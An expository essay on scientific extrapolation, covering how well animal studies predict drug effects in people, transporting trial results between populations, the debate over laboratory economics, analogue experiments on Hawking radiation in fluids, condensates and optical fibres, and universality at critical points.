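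The success rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and damaged spinal cords, in rats, mice and other small animals. About 20% of the studies led to trials in people. Of 83 drugs tested in people, only three (3.6%) were approved as new drugs for the injury treated in the animals. The figure rises to 49% if qualified approvals, regional approvals and approvals for other conditions are included. But approval for another condition is no evidence that the animals were a good model of the injury. Progesterone, for example, worked well against brain injury in dozens of rodent studies, then did no better than a placebo in two trials with about 2,000 patients in total.

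Some of these failures may reflect poor internal validity rather than differences between rodents and people. Entwistle and colleagues could confirm that experimenters had used a proper random method to assign animals to groups in only 18% of the studies. If an apparent benefit came from bias in the experiment, the drug never helped the rats, so there was no benefit to reproduce in people. Ineichen and colleagues think that weak design in both animal studies and early human trials explains much of the gap between the many promising results and the few approvals.

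Other failures are external. Researchers often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, and patients after about 19.4 minutes. Neither difference is due to species, and experimenters could remove both by using older animals and waiting longer to give the drugs.

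An industry group compared the side effects of 182 drugs in animals and in people. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for groups that campaign against animal experiments, report in *Six decades of evidence* that the animal studies had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%. The studies therefore detected about half of the harms that occurred in people, and they gave a false alarm in 16% of cases where people came to no harm. The likelihood ratio is 0.48/0.16, or 3, so finding a harm in animals triples the odds of finding it in people.

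*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) gives the corresponding probabilities. When a drug harmed animals, the chance of harm in people was 43%. When animals showed no harm, the chance of no harm in people was 86%, which Liu and Fan describe as strong prediction. But these numbers are consistent only if people were harmed in about 20% of cases overall. The chance of no harm was therefore about 80% before any animal test, and a finding of no harm in animals raised it by only six percentage points. Animal studies also rarely detect some kinds of harm. In Liu and Fan's data on 7,565 drugs, psychiatric problems made up 5.4% of the side effects of conventional drugs in people and less than 1% of those in animals.

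Researchers also rarely give people a drug that has failed in animals, so hardly anyone knows how many such drugs would have worked. The first statin could easily have been one of them. In the 1970s Akira Endo's team in Japan found that it did not lower cholesterol in rats, whose livers responded by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocked. It did lower cholesterol in hens, which the team tried next. Statins are now among the most widely used drugs in the world.

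Filipova and colleagues cite a review of published estimates in which agreement between animals and people ranged from 0 to 100%. The reviewers could not identify what caused the variation. An average rate is therefore little help in judging whether one drug's results in one set of rats will hold in people. That judgment requires a reason to think that these rats resemble people in the ways that matter for this drug.

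### The extrapolator's circle

It is hard to find such a reason without arguing in a circle. To know that rats respond to a chemical as people do, a toxicologist apparently has to know already how people respond to it, and then the rats are unnecessary. This problem is called the extrapolator's circle. The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to escape it in a 2008 book, which Trott discusses in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

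According to *Models and mechanisms*, a solution to the problem of extrapolating from animals to people has to explain how an animal can be a good guide even though it differs from people in ways that affect the result. It also has to explain how anyone can know that the animal is a good guide while knowing only a little about how people respond.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of causes that leads from the chemical to the disease in the animal. They then compare the animal with people only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. They can often skip some of those stages too. If any difference at an early stage would also show up at a later one, and the later stage matches, they don't need to check the earlier one.

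Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on maize and peanuts. It causes liver cancer in rats, while mice are far more resistant, so a toxicologist has to decide which animal is the better guide to people. Nobody could ethically find out by feeding aflatoxin to volunteers. AOP-Wiki, a database of the ways in which chemicals cause harm, divides the process into stages:

1. Enzymes in the liver turn aflatoxin into a reactive form.
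2. The reactive form binds to DNA, making what chemists call an adduct.
3. The cell fails to repair the DNA, or repairs it wrongly, which leaves a mutation that can start a tumour.

The livers of rats, mice and people all carry out the first stage. Mice then have an enzyme that is very good at neutralizing the reactive form before it reaches the DNA, while rats and people have nothing as effective. This is the important difference between the rodents, and in this respect people are more like rats.

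Toxicologists can learn how human livers process aflatoxin by studying liver samples and by looking for adducts in the urine of people who have eaten mouldy food. The urine test checks both activation and detoxification, because there would be few adducts if human livers did not activate aflatoxin or if they detoxified it as well as mouse livers do. Neither method requires knowing beforehand whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people, so the argument is not circular.

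Surveys also link aflatoxin with liver cancer in places where people eat a lot of contaminated food. Hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, is common in many of the same places, so the surveys alone could be confounded. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together, because the animal experiments avoid this confounding and the surveys study people directly, so differences between species don't affect them.

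The difficult part of Steel's method is knowing where differences are likely. Toxicologists judge this from earlier comparisons between species, and they can be wrong. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992) found in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* that even between rats and mice, a chemical that causes cancer in one species does so in the other only about 75% of the time.

Researchers may also have the chain of causes wrong, or know only part of it. Doctors used to give heart attack patients certain drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because extra heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. But a trial in the late 1980s found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

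Philosophers disagree about how far extrapolation depends on knowing such mechanisms. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares Steel's method with three others: counting the species in which a result holds, relying on how closely species are related, and looking for agreement among different models. It concludes that a method is more reliable the more directly it shows that the mechanisms are alike. *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021) argues that extrapolation can do without evidence about mechanisms. The history of statins gives some support to both views. Success in several other species was a reason to expect success in people, whatever the mechanism, but researchers needed to know about the rats' enzymes to see why they could discount the results in rats.

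### Adjusting the result of a trial

When researchers extrapolate from one group of people to another, they can often count the differences that matter. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose organisers want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. Pearl and Bareinboim give this transport formula:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

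Here *y* is the outcome, *do*(*x*) again marks an intervention, and *z* is a trait such as age. The star marks probabilities in the target population. Researchers predict the success rate in the target population by averaging the trial's success rates for each age group, weighted by each group's share of the target population.

Suppose that the treatment succeeds in 30% of young people and 10% of old people. In a trial group that is 70% young, the overall success rate is

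$$0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.24$$

In a target population that is only 20% young, it is

$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.14$$

The treatment is no less effective for any age group in the target population than in the trial, but the target has fewer of the people it helps most. To find the benefit, researchers must also make the same adjustment to the recovery rate of untreated people. If 5% of untreated people recover in every age group, the benefit falls from 19 percentage points in the trial to 9 in the target.

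Researchers need to observe only the target's mix of ages, which they can get from a census without anyone there taking the treatment. But they must assume that people in the target would respond as people in the same age group did in the trial. If the target's old people are frailer than the trial's, or its doctors start treatment later, the 14% figure may be wrong, and researchers could not tell from the census.

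Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They propose a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an extra mark on every variable whose causes might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that the same process determines it in both populations, so critics can see each assumption and dispute it.

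The assumptions matter because the right adjustment can differ even when the records are the same. Suppose the trial's organisers had recorded people's fluency in English instead of their age, and that in the trial city all the young people were fluent and none of the old people were. They would have found a success rate of 30% among fluent people and 10% among the rest. Now suppose 20% of the target population is fluent. If all the young people and none of the old people are fluent there too, the adjusted figure of 14% is right. But if the target population is 70% young and most of its young people have not learned English, the right figure is 24%, and the adjustment has introduced an error. The fluency records are identical in both cases, so researchers need to know why fewer people are fluent.

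The simple formula also fails if the treatment changes the trait. Suppose that, among people taking a drug, 90% of those with low cholesterol and 70% of those with high cholesterol avoid a heart attack. In the target, 20% of people have low cholesterol now, but 60% would if everyone took the drug. Researchers should weight the two rates by the shares that would apply after treatment, which gives 82%, whereas today's shares give 74%. They can estimate the 60% from people in the target who already take the drug, provided that no other factor affects both who takes it and their cholesterol.

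*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that, for any diagram of this sort, either produces a correct formula or shows that none exists. Someone still has to draw the diagram, and the procedure cannot check whether it is right.

That requirement may bring back the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that some econometric methods for extrapolating from experiments require so much knowledge of the target that researchers could work out the effect from that knowledge alone. The transport formula would have the same problem if researchers could show that old people in New York respond like old people in Los Angeles only by treating some of the New Yorkers. Usually there are other ways. If trials in several cities have found the same success rate among old people,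 researchers have some reason to expect that rate in another city, although this induction could fail.

Khosrowi also doubts that Steel's method would help much in economics. The doubt seems reasonable, since biologists probably know more about the stages between a toxin and a tumour than economists know about the stages between a cash grant and a child's exam results.

### What a laboratory cannot settle by itself

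Economists also do experiments on people, and argue about what the results show. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. In 1990 the economists Chu and Chu found that such inconsistencies became much less common in the laboratory when someone could profit from them by trading. Their finding leaves open whether the same happens in real markets.

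Francesco Guala, a philosopher who studies experimental economics, holds that laboratory experiments cannot answer that question by themselves. *Against Applicability* (Jones 2007) sets out his argument in order to attack it. Experimenters can bring features of a market into the laboratory and see whether an effect survives, but Guala thinks they learn only how the effect holds up under various laboratory conditions. They cannot specify everything about a particular market that might make a difference. To establish external validity, they need a separate hypothesis that the experiment and the market are alike in the relevant ways, tested against data from the market. Guala thinks physics largely avoids this problem because its theories are mostly about the purified conditions physicists create in laboratories.

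Jones replies that no scientist controls for everything. Experimenters control the few factors that are likely to matter, and so do economists who study real markets. If controlling only some factors ruled out learning from experiments, it would rule out learning from field studies too. When an experiment and a market give different results, some relevant cause must differ between them, and experimenters can look for it with further experiments. Jones also points out that a researcher who matches an experiment to one market still has to extrapolate to the next. In physics, cosmologists apply results from particle accelerators to the universe at large, so the line between the sciences is not where Guala draws it.

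Guala (2014), in *The Role of Experiments in Economics*, answers a later version of this criticism and maintains all the disputed claims: that laboratory work cannot test external validity, that inferences to the outside world are arguments by analogy, and that laboratory sciences differ from other sciences. Guala also suggests that some of Jones's objections may stem from misunderstandings.

The transport formula helps show what Jones and Guala each get right. An experimenter can find out how inconsistent betting depends on opportunities to trade, just as a trial can show how recovery depends on age. Jones is right that this bears on external validity, because researchers learn from it which differences to worry about. But Guala is right that experiments can't show how much trading of that kind goes on in a particular market, just as a trial in Los Angeles can't show how old New Yorkers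 are. The same limit applies to cosmologists, who can apply accelerator results to the early universe because they have observations from which to work out how hot and dense it was.

Researchers can extrapolate without experimenting on the target, but they need some information from it, even if it is only a urine sample or a census. This information can show the conditions on which a phenomenon depends without showing the phenomenon itself. For example, a census is useful even though it contains nothing about how people respond to a treatment, and earthquake waves are useful even though they do not show how well the Earth's core conducts heat. If researchers cannot observe those conditions in the target, they have to rely on a theory of what the conditions are.

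## Laboratory models of black holes

Physicists have no measurements, even indirect ones, of the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted black holes emit, so since the 2000s they have looked for the same effect in analogue experiments with flowing water, cold gases and optical fibres.

### Hawking's prediction

In 1974 Hawking applied quantum theory to the space around a black hole. In quantum theory even empty space has fluctuations, and near a horizon these can turn into pairs of particles. One particle escapes while its partner falls in with negative energy, so the radiation costs the black hole some of its mass. The escaping particles have a thermal spectrum, the mix of energies that a warm body gives off, with temperature

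$$T=\frac{\hbar c^3}{8\pi G k_B M}$$

Here *M* is the black hole's mass, *c* the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *k*<sub>B</sub> Boltzmann's constant. *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics* (Bernal, Cortés-Ortiz and Bermudez, 2026) gives a temperature of 6.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin for a black hole as heavy as the Sun. Heavier black holes are colder. The background radiation left over from the early universe is at 2.7 kelvin, about 44 million times as hot as the Sun-mass black hole. A black hole as warm as the background would have about 60% of the Moon's mass, and nobody has found one that light.

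The prediction also has a theoretical weakness. Hawking treated gravity as a fixed background without quantum effects, an approximation that physicists expect to fail at around the Planck length, 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres. But the wavelength of an escaping wave shrinks exponentially when traced back in time towards the horizon. Radiation from a black hole of one solar mass has a typical wavelength of about 50 kilometres. Near the horizon, this falls to about a third of its value for every 20 millionths of a second traced back, so it drops below the Planck length in less than two thousandths of a second.

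This is the trans-Planckian problem. Balbinot and Fabbri (2025) explain in *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* that it raises the suspicion that the radiation is an artefact of using an approximation beyond its valid range. Physicists have derived the same temperature in several other ways, but Bernal and colleagues note that they all rely on doubtful assumptions about extremely short lengths, so the derivations could share an error.

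### Sound that cannot escape

In 1981 the physicist William Unruh found a similar situation in ordinary fluids. If a fluid flows faster than sound travels through it, the flow carries every sound wave downstream, including those heading upstream. No sound can leave the fast region, just as no light can leave a black hole.

The resemblance is mathematical as well as pictorial. Barceló, Liberati and Visser, in *Analogue Gravity*, derive it from fluid mechanics in three steps:

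1. They start from the conservation of mass and Newton's second law, for a fluid that has no viscosity, does not swirl, and has a pressure that depends only on its density.
2. They divide the motion into a background flow and a small disturbance, which is the sound, and keep only the terms proportional to the disturbance.
3. They combine the equations into a single one for a quantity φ, whose slope gives the extra velocity due to the sound.

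The result is

$$\partial_t\!\left[\frac{\rho}{c^2}D\phi\right]+\nabla\cdot\left[\frac{\rho\,\mathbf v}{c^2}D\phi\right]=\nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla\phi),\qquad D=\partial_t+\mathbf v\cdot\nabla$$

where ρ is the fluid's density, **v** its velocity and *c* now the speed of sound. This is exactly the equation for a massless field in a curved spacetime. Along one direction, the geometry of that spacetime is

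$$ds^2=\frac{\rho}{c}\left[-(c^2-v^2)\,dt^2-2v\,dx\,dt+dx^2\right]$$

Physicists can write the geometry of a black hole in the same form, apart from the factor in front. In this form, space behaves like a river flowing inwards at a speed of $\sqrt{2GM/r}$ at distance *r* from the centre. For a black hole of one solar mass, this speed equals the speed of light 3 kilometres from the centre, at the event horizon. The fluid likewise has a sonic horizon where its flow reaches the speed of sound.

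Hawking's derivation depends on how waves behave near a horizon, not on what produced the horizon. Unruh could therefore apply it to sound, whose quantum particles are called phonons. The predicted temperature is

$$T=\frac{\hbar}{2\pi k_B}\left|\frac{d(v-c)}{dx}\right|_{v=c}$$

so it depends on how steeply the flow overtakes the speed of sound. Putting in the river of space around a black hole gives Hawking's formula again. A fluid needs a very steep gradient to produce even a billionth of a kelvin (a nanokelvin): the difference between flow and sound speed has to change by about 0.8 millimetres per second over a thousandth of a millimetre.

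| Black hole | Flowing fluid |
|---|---|
| Light or another field | Sound |
| Speed of light | Speed of sound |
| Inward flow of space | Flow of the fluid |
| Event horizon | Place where the flow reaches the speed of sound |
| Surface gravity | Gradient of flow speed minus sound speed |
| Unknown physics at the Planck length | Known physics of atoms |
| Einstein's equations | No counterpart |

Einstein's equations determine how matter and energy curve spacetime. A fluid obeys the laws of fluid mechanics instead, so it can reproduce how waves travel through a given geometry but not how gravity produces that geometry or how a black hole shrinks as it radiates.

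Sound cannot have a wavelength much shorter than the distance between atoms, so the wave equation must fail near the sonic horizon, much as Hawking's approximation should fail near a black hole. Fluids have an advantage here because physicists know what replaces the wave equation. Balbinot and Fabbri discuss Bose–Einstein condensates, gases so cold that most of their atoms share one quantum state. Physicists can calculate from the standard theory of condensates, without any appeal to black holes, that a condensate with a sonic horizon emits pairs of phonons.

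They can also calculate when Unruh's formula is accurate. Each condensate has a healing length, below which sound stops obeying the simple wave equation. If the flow changes over a distance that is long compared with the healing length, the phonons have the temperature that Unruh's formula gives, up to a maximum frequency at which emission stops. The formula fails if the flow changes abruptly, because it gives an infinite temperature for a sudden step, whereas the phonons' actual temperature has a limit set by the healing length.

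### Stimulated and spontaneous emission

Hawking's radiation is spontaneous: it comes from a horizon that no particles are approaching. But a horizon should also convert incoming waves into pairs of outgoing ones, which is stimulated emission. The lectures *Black holes and Hawking radiation in spacetime and its analogues* (2012) show how the two are related. If *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of incoming particles with positive and negative energy, the number that leave the horizon at angular frequency ω is

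$$N=\frac{n_+ + e^{-2\pi\omega/\kappa}\,(n_-+1)}{1-e^{-2\pi\omega/\kappa}}$$

where κ is the gradient in the temperature formula. The 1 in the brackets is the spontaneous part. It remains when both incoming numbers are zero, and the formula then gives Hawking's thermal spectrum.

Stimulated emission is much easier to detect, because an experimenter can send in a strong wave. Measuring it tests the same exponential factor, but water waves and laser pulses contain so many quanta that the extra 1 makes no visible difference. Such an experiment can show that a horizon converts waves as the theory requires, but not that it emits anything on its own.

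### Waves in a water tank

*Measurement of stimulated Hawking emission in an analogue system* (Weinfurtner, Tedford and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in Vancouver with surface waves on water, which obey equations similar to those for sound. The team placed an obstacle shaped like an aeroplane wing on the bottom of a channel 6.2 metres long and 15 centimetres wide, and the water sped up as it passed over. A moving mesh downstream made long waves, about 2 millimetres high, that travelled against the current until it became too fast for them.

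This arrangement imitates a white hole, a time-reversed black hole that waves cannot enter. The current turned each long wave into two kinds of short wave and swept them downstream. One kind corresponds to Hawking radiation, and the other, which has negative energy in the relevant sense, corresponds to its partner. The team lit the surface with a sheet of laser light and filmed the waves at nine frequencies between 0.02 and 0.67 hertz.

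If the conversion is thermal, the strength of the negative waves relative to the positive ones should fall exponentially with frequency. The measured ratio fell by a factor of *e* for every 0.11 hertz, which corresponds to a temperature of 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> kelvin. When the team made the incoming waves 50% larger, the outgoing ones grew in proportion, so the effect did not arise because the waves were too large for the theory to apply. Spontaneous emission could not be observed, because the water was some 60 trillion times hotter than the temperature calculated from the waves.

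It is much less clear that the tank had a horizon. Weinfurtner and colleagues acknowledged that the waves did not turn back at the kind of horizon assumed in the usual calculation, so they could predict the temperature only to within an order of magnitude. Belgiorno, Cacciatori and Viganò (2026) report in *Analogue Gravity: The Subcritical Case* that later analyses found the flow never formed a horizon. Their own calculation, for a simplified model, shows that a current slightly too slow to form a horizon can still produce pairs of waves. But the spectrum is not thermal, and the pairs do not include a true Hawking partner.

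In their model, both kinds of short wave also weaken together as the frequency falls towards zero, whereas true Hawking emission strengthens. The Vancouver team relied mainly on the ratio between the two kinds, which can hide this difference. The experiment is good evidence that a current converts waves roughly as Hawking's theory describes, but poor evidence that a horizon was responsible.

### Pairs of phonons in a cold gas

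Spontaneous emission requires a much colder and quieter fluid. Jeff Steinhauer's laboratory at the Technion in Israel uses condensates of rubidium atoms held in a narrow laser beam. A second laser creates a sharp drop in energy, like a waterfall, and sweeps it along the gas. Atoms that go over the drop speed up until they move faster than sound.

*Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (Steinhauer 2015, published 2016) reported spontaneous emission from such a horizon. The gas approached the drop at 0.24 millimetres per second, less than half the local speed of sound, and left it at 1.02 millimetres per second, four times the speed of sound there. The phonons were too faint to pick out in a single image, but the two members of a pair leave the horizon together, so they should cause slight changes in density at matching distances on either side. Steinhauer ran the experiment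 4,600 times over six days, compared the density at every pair of points, and found a band of correlations about where these pairs should produce one.

Steinhauer inferred a temperature of 1.2 nanokelvin from the fluctuations outside the horizon. This was slightly above theorists' estimates of the maximum temperature, which were equivalent to about 0.8 to 1.1 nanokelvin.

Steinhauer also reported that the pairs were entangled, meaning that they were more closely correlated than classical waves can be. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) describes entanglement as the sign that the radiation is a quantum effect. If an average of *N* phonons leave on each side at some frequency, a measure of their correlation cannot exceed *N*² without entanglement, but can reach *N*(*N* + 1) with it. For *N* = 0.1 the limits are 0.01 and 0.11, while for *N* = 10 they are 100 and 110. Steinhauer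 found entanglement at high energies, where it is easiest to recognise because phonons are rare.

At low energies the pairs were not entangled, and they were either fewer or less correlated than expected, by a factor of about 3.6. Steinhauer suggested that the longest waves may not have had time to form.

*Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) challenged the result, and Steinhauer published a reply. Some weak points are clear from the original paper. Steinhauer multiplied the measured fluctuations by 2.2, probably because flaws in the optics had made them look too small. The number of phonons depends on this correction because it is the excess over the fluctuations expected at absolute zero. The entanglement test also assumes that phonons of different frequencies are uncorrelated, which Steinhauer called reasonable but did not test independently. Random error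 is a smaller concern, because the entanglement would disappear only if the correlation band were 90% wider, and the uncertainty in its width was 16%.

The laboratory then improved its magnets, lenses and temperature control and made a gentler horizon, for which Unruh's formula should be more accurate. *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018, published in 2019) describes 7,400 runs with a condensate of 8,000 atoms. The team calculated the gradient at the horizon from the average density of the gas, which gave a predicted temperature of 0.35 nanokelvin. The thermal spectrum for that temperature matched the measured correlations very well, without any adjustment to make it fit.

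This is a better test than the one in 2016, because the prediction came from the flow and the measurement from the correlations. But the team compared the data with one predicted curve and did not report a separately fitted temperature with its uncertainty, so it is hard to tell how different the temperature could have been and still matched the data. *Departing from thermality of analogue Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate* (2019) disputes how closely the radiation follows a thermal spectrum.

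Muñoz de Nova and colleagues trusted the correlations because "not many sources of such correlations come to mind" apart from Hawking radiation. That is a fair reason for confidence, but there may be sources they did not think of. The OPERA collaboration could not explain why its neutrinos seemed to arrive early until it found faults in its timing equipment.

Kolobov, Golubkov and colleagues repeated the measurement at different times after the horizon formed (*Spontaneous Hawking radiation and beyond*, 2019, published in 2021). Hawking's calculation is for a steady black hole, and the emission stayed roughly constant at the spontaneous level until a second, inner horizon formed in the supersonic gas. This makes it less likely that the original 2019 result was a brief disturbance from creating the horizon.

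In 2014 the laboratory also reported a "black hole laser", in which phonons bounce between two horizons and produce ever more Hawking radiation. Its 2021 paper, *Confirmation of stimulated Hawking radiation, but not of black hole lasing*, corrected that claim. The paper found stimulated Hawking radiation in the data but no lasing. The phonons that stimulated the radiation may have come from another process in the flowing gas.

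### Light in glass

Light can also form a horizon for other light. An intense laser pulse in an optical fibre slightly raises the refractive index of the glass around it, which slows any light that catches up with the pulse. For an observer moving with the pulse, the glass flows past, and weaker light can get stuck at the pulse's edge.

In 2010 a team that included Belgiorno and Cacciatori reported spontaneous Hawking radiation from laser pulses in a block of glass, but this early claim did not hold up. Unruh and others objected, and the cause of the light is still uncertain. *A Brief Review of Quantum Tunneling* (2025) counts the claim among those that physicists have challenged.

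Fibre experiments have made steadier progress, mostly with stimulated emission. In 2008 a team at St Andrews in Scotland sent a continuous infrared beam into a fibre along with short, intense pulses and saw the beam's frequency shift at the horizon. The partner waves, which have a negative frequency for an observer moving with the pulse, were harder to find. They appear in the laboratory as ultraviolet light, only about one nanometre in wavelength from ultraviolet light that the pulse makes by itself.

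*Observation of Stimulated Hawking Radiation in Optics* (2018) reports the first detection of the partner waves, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. The team measured the ultraviolet light with and without a weaker probe pulse and subtracted one spectrum from the other. A peak remained at about the predicted wavelength, and it grew in proportion to the probe's power, as stimulated emission should. In 2022 a group in Mexico made two such conversions interfere, which showed that the horizon preserves the phase relationship between the waves.

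Procopio, Aguero-Santacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Backreaction of stimulated Hawking radiation in an optical analogue*, looked for the radiation's effect on the pulse that produces it. They used probes at six infrared wavelengths and found a lopsided pattern of ultraviolet peaks, as their theory predicted. The Hawking signal and the apparent reaction of the pulse also fitted thermal spectra whose temperatures agreed to within 2%.

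The reaction should grow with the square of the probe's power, but the team could not test this because the equipment drifts during a measurement, which can take up to 12 hours. They therefore cannot rule out other interactions between the pulses. The temperature also depends on the shape of the whole pulse, not just the gradient at the horizon, so the experiment does not test the simple form of Unruh's formula.

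*Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation* (Urtubey, Lombardo and Villar, 2026) describes another recent fibre experiment, in which a single photon stimulated the emission and a single photon came out. This is close to the spontaneous limit, where *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are zero, but the emission was still stimulated. As of late 2026 nobody has clearly detected spontaneous Hawking radiation in a fibre.

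Superconducting circuits may offer a better chance of detecting analogue Hawking radiation. One team has built a small black hole analogue from a chain of ten superconducting quantum bits. Urtubey and colleagues calculate that a longer circuit, with a magnetic pulse running along it, could emit this radiation at a temperature of 113 millikelvin, well above the 10 to 20 millikelvin that a good refrigerator reaches. They estimate that detectors could distinguish radiation above 73 millikelvin from the background, but nobody has built the longer circuit.

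### How secure the results are

The evidence for the stimulated effect is strongest in optical fibres. Several laboratories have seen light change frequency at the moving pulse, and the ultraviolet partner appears at the frequency the theory predicts and responds to the probe's power as expected. A similar conversion occurs in the water tank, but the tank has no horizon, so the conversion is not strictly the Hawking effect.

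The evidence for spontaneous emission comes mainly from the condensates. The standard theory of condensates adds support beyond the measurements, because it already implies that the phonons should be there. A failure to find them would have suggested a fault in the apparatus. By the standards of Evans and Thébault, the claim that these condensates spontaneously emit pairs of phonons seems well supported. The claims that the pairs are entangled and that their temperature matches Unruh's formula are less secure, because they depend more on the optical corrections, the assumption about frequencies and the details of the fit.

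None of these claims is established yet. The experiments published in 2016, 2019 and 2021 came from one laboratory, which improved its apparatus between them but kept the same basic method. Like OPERA's second run, they could all share an error, perhaps in how the laboratory images the gas or infers phonons from its density. No other laboratory has yet checked the results by detecting the phonons in a different way.

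## When different materials behave alike

Even if physicists were certain that a cold gas of rubidium atoms emits Hawking's radiation in the form of sound, they would need a reason to expect a black hole to radiate too, because the two are made of different things. Geophysicists at least knew that their foil and the Earth's core are both mostly iron. But quite different materials sometimes behave alike, and in the best cases physicists have both measured the similarity and explained it.

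### Fluids and magnets

If someone heats water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at 374 degrees Celsius nothing distinguishes them. A magnet does something similar. Its magnetisation shrinks as it warms and vanishes at a definite temperature. Physicists call both of these critical points. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2018), in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation*, give the power laws that hold close to one:

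$$M\sim|t|^{\beta},\qquad C\sim|t|^{-\alpha},\qquad \chi\sim|t|^{-\gamma}$$

Here *t* is the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature. *M* is the magnetisation or, in a fluid, the difference in density between liquid and vapour. *C* is the specific heat, and χ measures how strongly the magnet responds to a magnetic field, or the fluid to pressure. The powers α, β and γ are the critical exponents.

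In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight substances, including neon, oxygen and methane. Their critical temperatures ranged from 44 to 290 kelvin, but once Guggenheim had rescaled the axes, the points fell on one curve, with β close to a third. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek measured β for the magnetic order in manganese fluoride, a crystal, and got 0.335. Later experiments and calculations gave these values:

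| | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids, measured | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Magnets with one preferred axis, measured | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Renormalisation theory, for both | 0.326 | 1.237 |
| Landau's theory of the 1930s | 0.5 | 1 |

Landau's theory uses average values and neglects fluctuations, and its error is large. At 0.1% below the critical temperature, |*t*|<sup>β</sup> is 0.105 with the correct exponent and 0.032 with Landau's.

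Fluctuations matter because, near a critical point, particles become correlated over very long distances, although the forces between them reach only their neighbours. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson worked out how to deal with this by repeating three steps, a procedure that physicists call renormalisation:

1. Average over the fluctuations with the shortest wavelengths, say those between the shortest and twice the shortest.
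2. Shrink all lengths by half, so that the coarser description has the same smallest distance as the original.
3. Rescale the size of the fluctuations so that the equations recover their original form.

The new equations differ from the old ones only in their coupling constants, the numbers that set the strengths of the interactions. Some of these constants shrink towards zero as the steps are repeated, and they contain nearly all the differences between neon and manganese fluoride. For fluids and single-axis magnets, even the slowest to shrink falls to about 56% of its value with each doubling of the length scale, so only 0.3% is left after ten doublings. The distance from the critical temperature instead roughly triples with each doubling. Physicists calculate the exponents from growth rates like this one.

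Only the number of dimensions of space and the symmetry of the interactions survive the procedure. A magnet whose atoms can point in any direction has a different symmetry from one with a single preferred axis, and its β is about 0.37. Magnets therefore do not all share one set of exponents, and those with one preferred axis share theirs with fluids.

The same material can behave differently as a thin film and in bulk, as Tajik, Desrochers and Stamp (2025) describe for helium in *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity*. In bulk superfluid helium, a large number of atoms share one quantum state. In a film, fluctuations prevent this even at absolute zero. The film can still be a superfluid, but above a certain temperature, pairs of tiny whirlpools separate in large numbers and destroy the superfluidity. Someone who wanted to predict this behavior in a helium film would learn more from another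 two-dimensional system than from bulk helium.

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) distinguishes robust phenomena from universal ones. A phenomenon is robust if it does not depend on which of the possible small-scale theories of one kind of system is true, and universal if it is the same across several materials. Wilson's procedure establishes both at once, because a constant that shrinks to zero does not affect the phenomenon, whether it represents an unknown detail of neon or a difference between neon and a magnet.

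### Hawking radiation without the details

Physicists would like a similar argument for Hawking radiation, whose derivation depends on waves far too short for current theory to describe. In *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect* (2005), Unruh and Schützhold asked what conditions those waves must meet for Hawking's result to hold.

They begin by changing the dispersion relation, the rule that connects a wave's frequency to its wavelength. In units in which light has speed 1, the changed rule is

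$$(\omega+vk)^2=k^2-f(k)$$

where ω is the frequency, *v* the velocity of the inflowing space or fluid, and *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength. The correction *f* is negligible for long waves. In a fluid it describes the effects of atoms, and in a black hole it stands in for whatever quantum gravity does.

Without the correction, an outgoing wave traced back towards the horizon gets shorter without limit. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* reports that Unruh showed by computer simulation in 1995 that this does not happen in a fluid made of atoms. If short waves travel more slowly than long ones, the outgoing wave comes from two short waves that started outside the horizon. The flow carried them inwards until they turned into a long wave near the horizon. One of the two has positive frequency for an observer falling in, and the other has negative frequency. Unruh and Schützhold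 calculate their strengths, α and β (not the critical exponents), and find

$$|\beta|=e^{-\pi\omega/\kappa}\,|\alpha|$$

where κ is the gradient at the horizon. The correction *f* determines how short the two waves are, but it affects both strengths equally and cancels from the ratio. Quantum theory also requires that |α|² − |β|² = 1, so

$$|\beta|^2=\frac{1}{e^{2\pi\omega/\kappa}-1}$$

This is the number of particles emitted at frequency ω, and it is Hawking's thermal spectrum. The calculation also works if short waves travel faster than light, in which case they come from inside the black hole.

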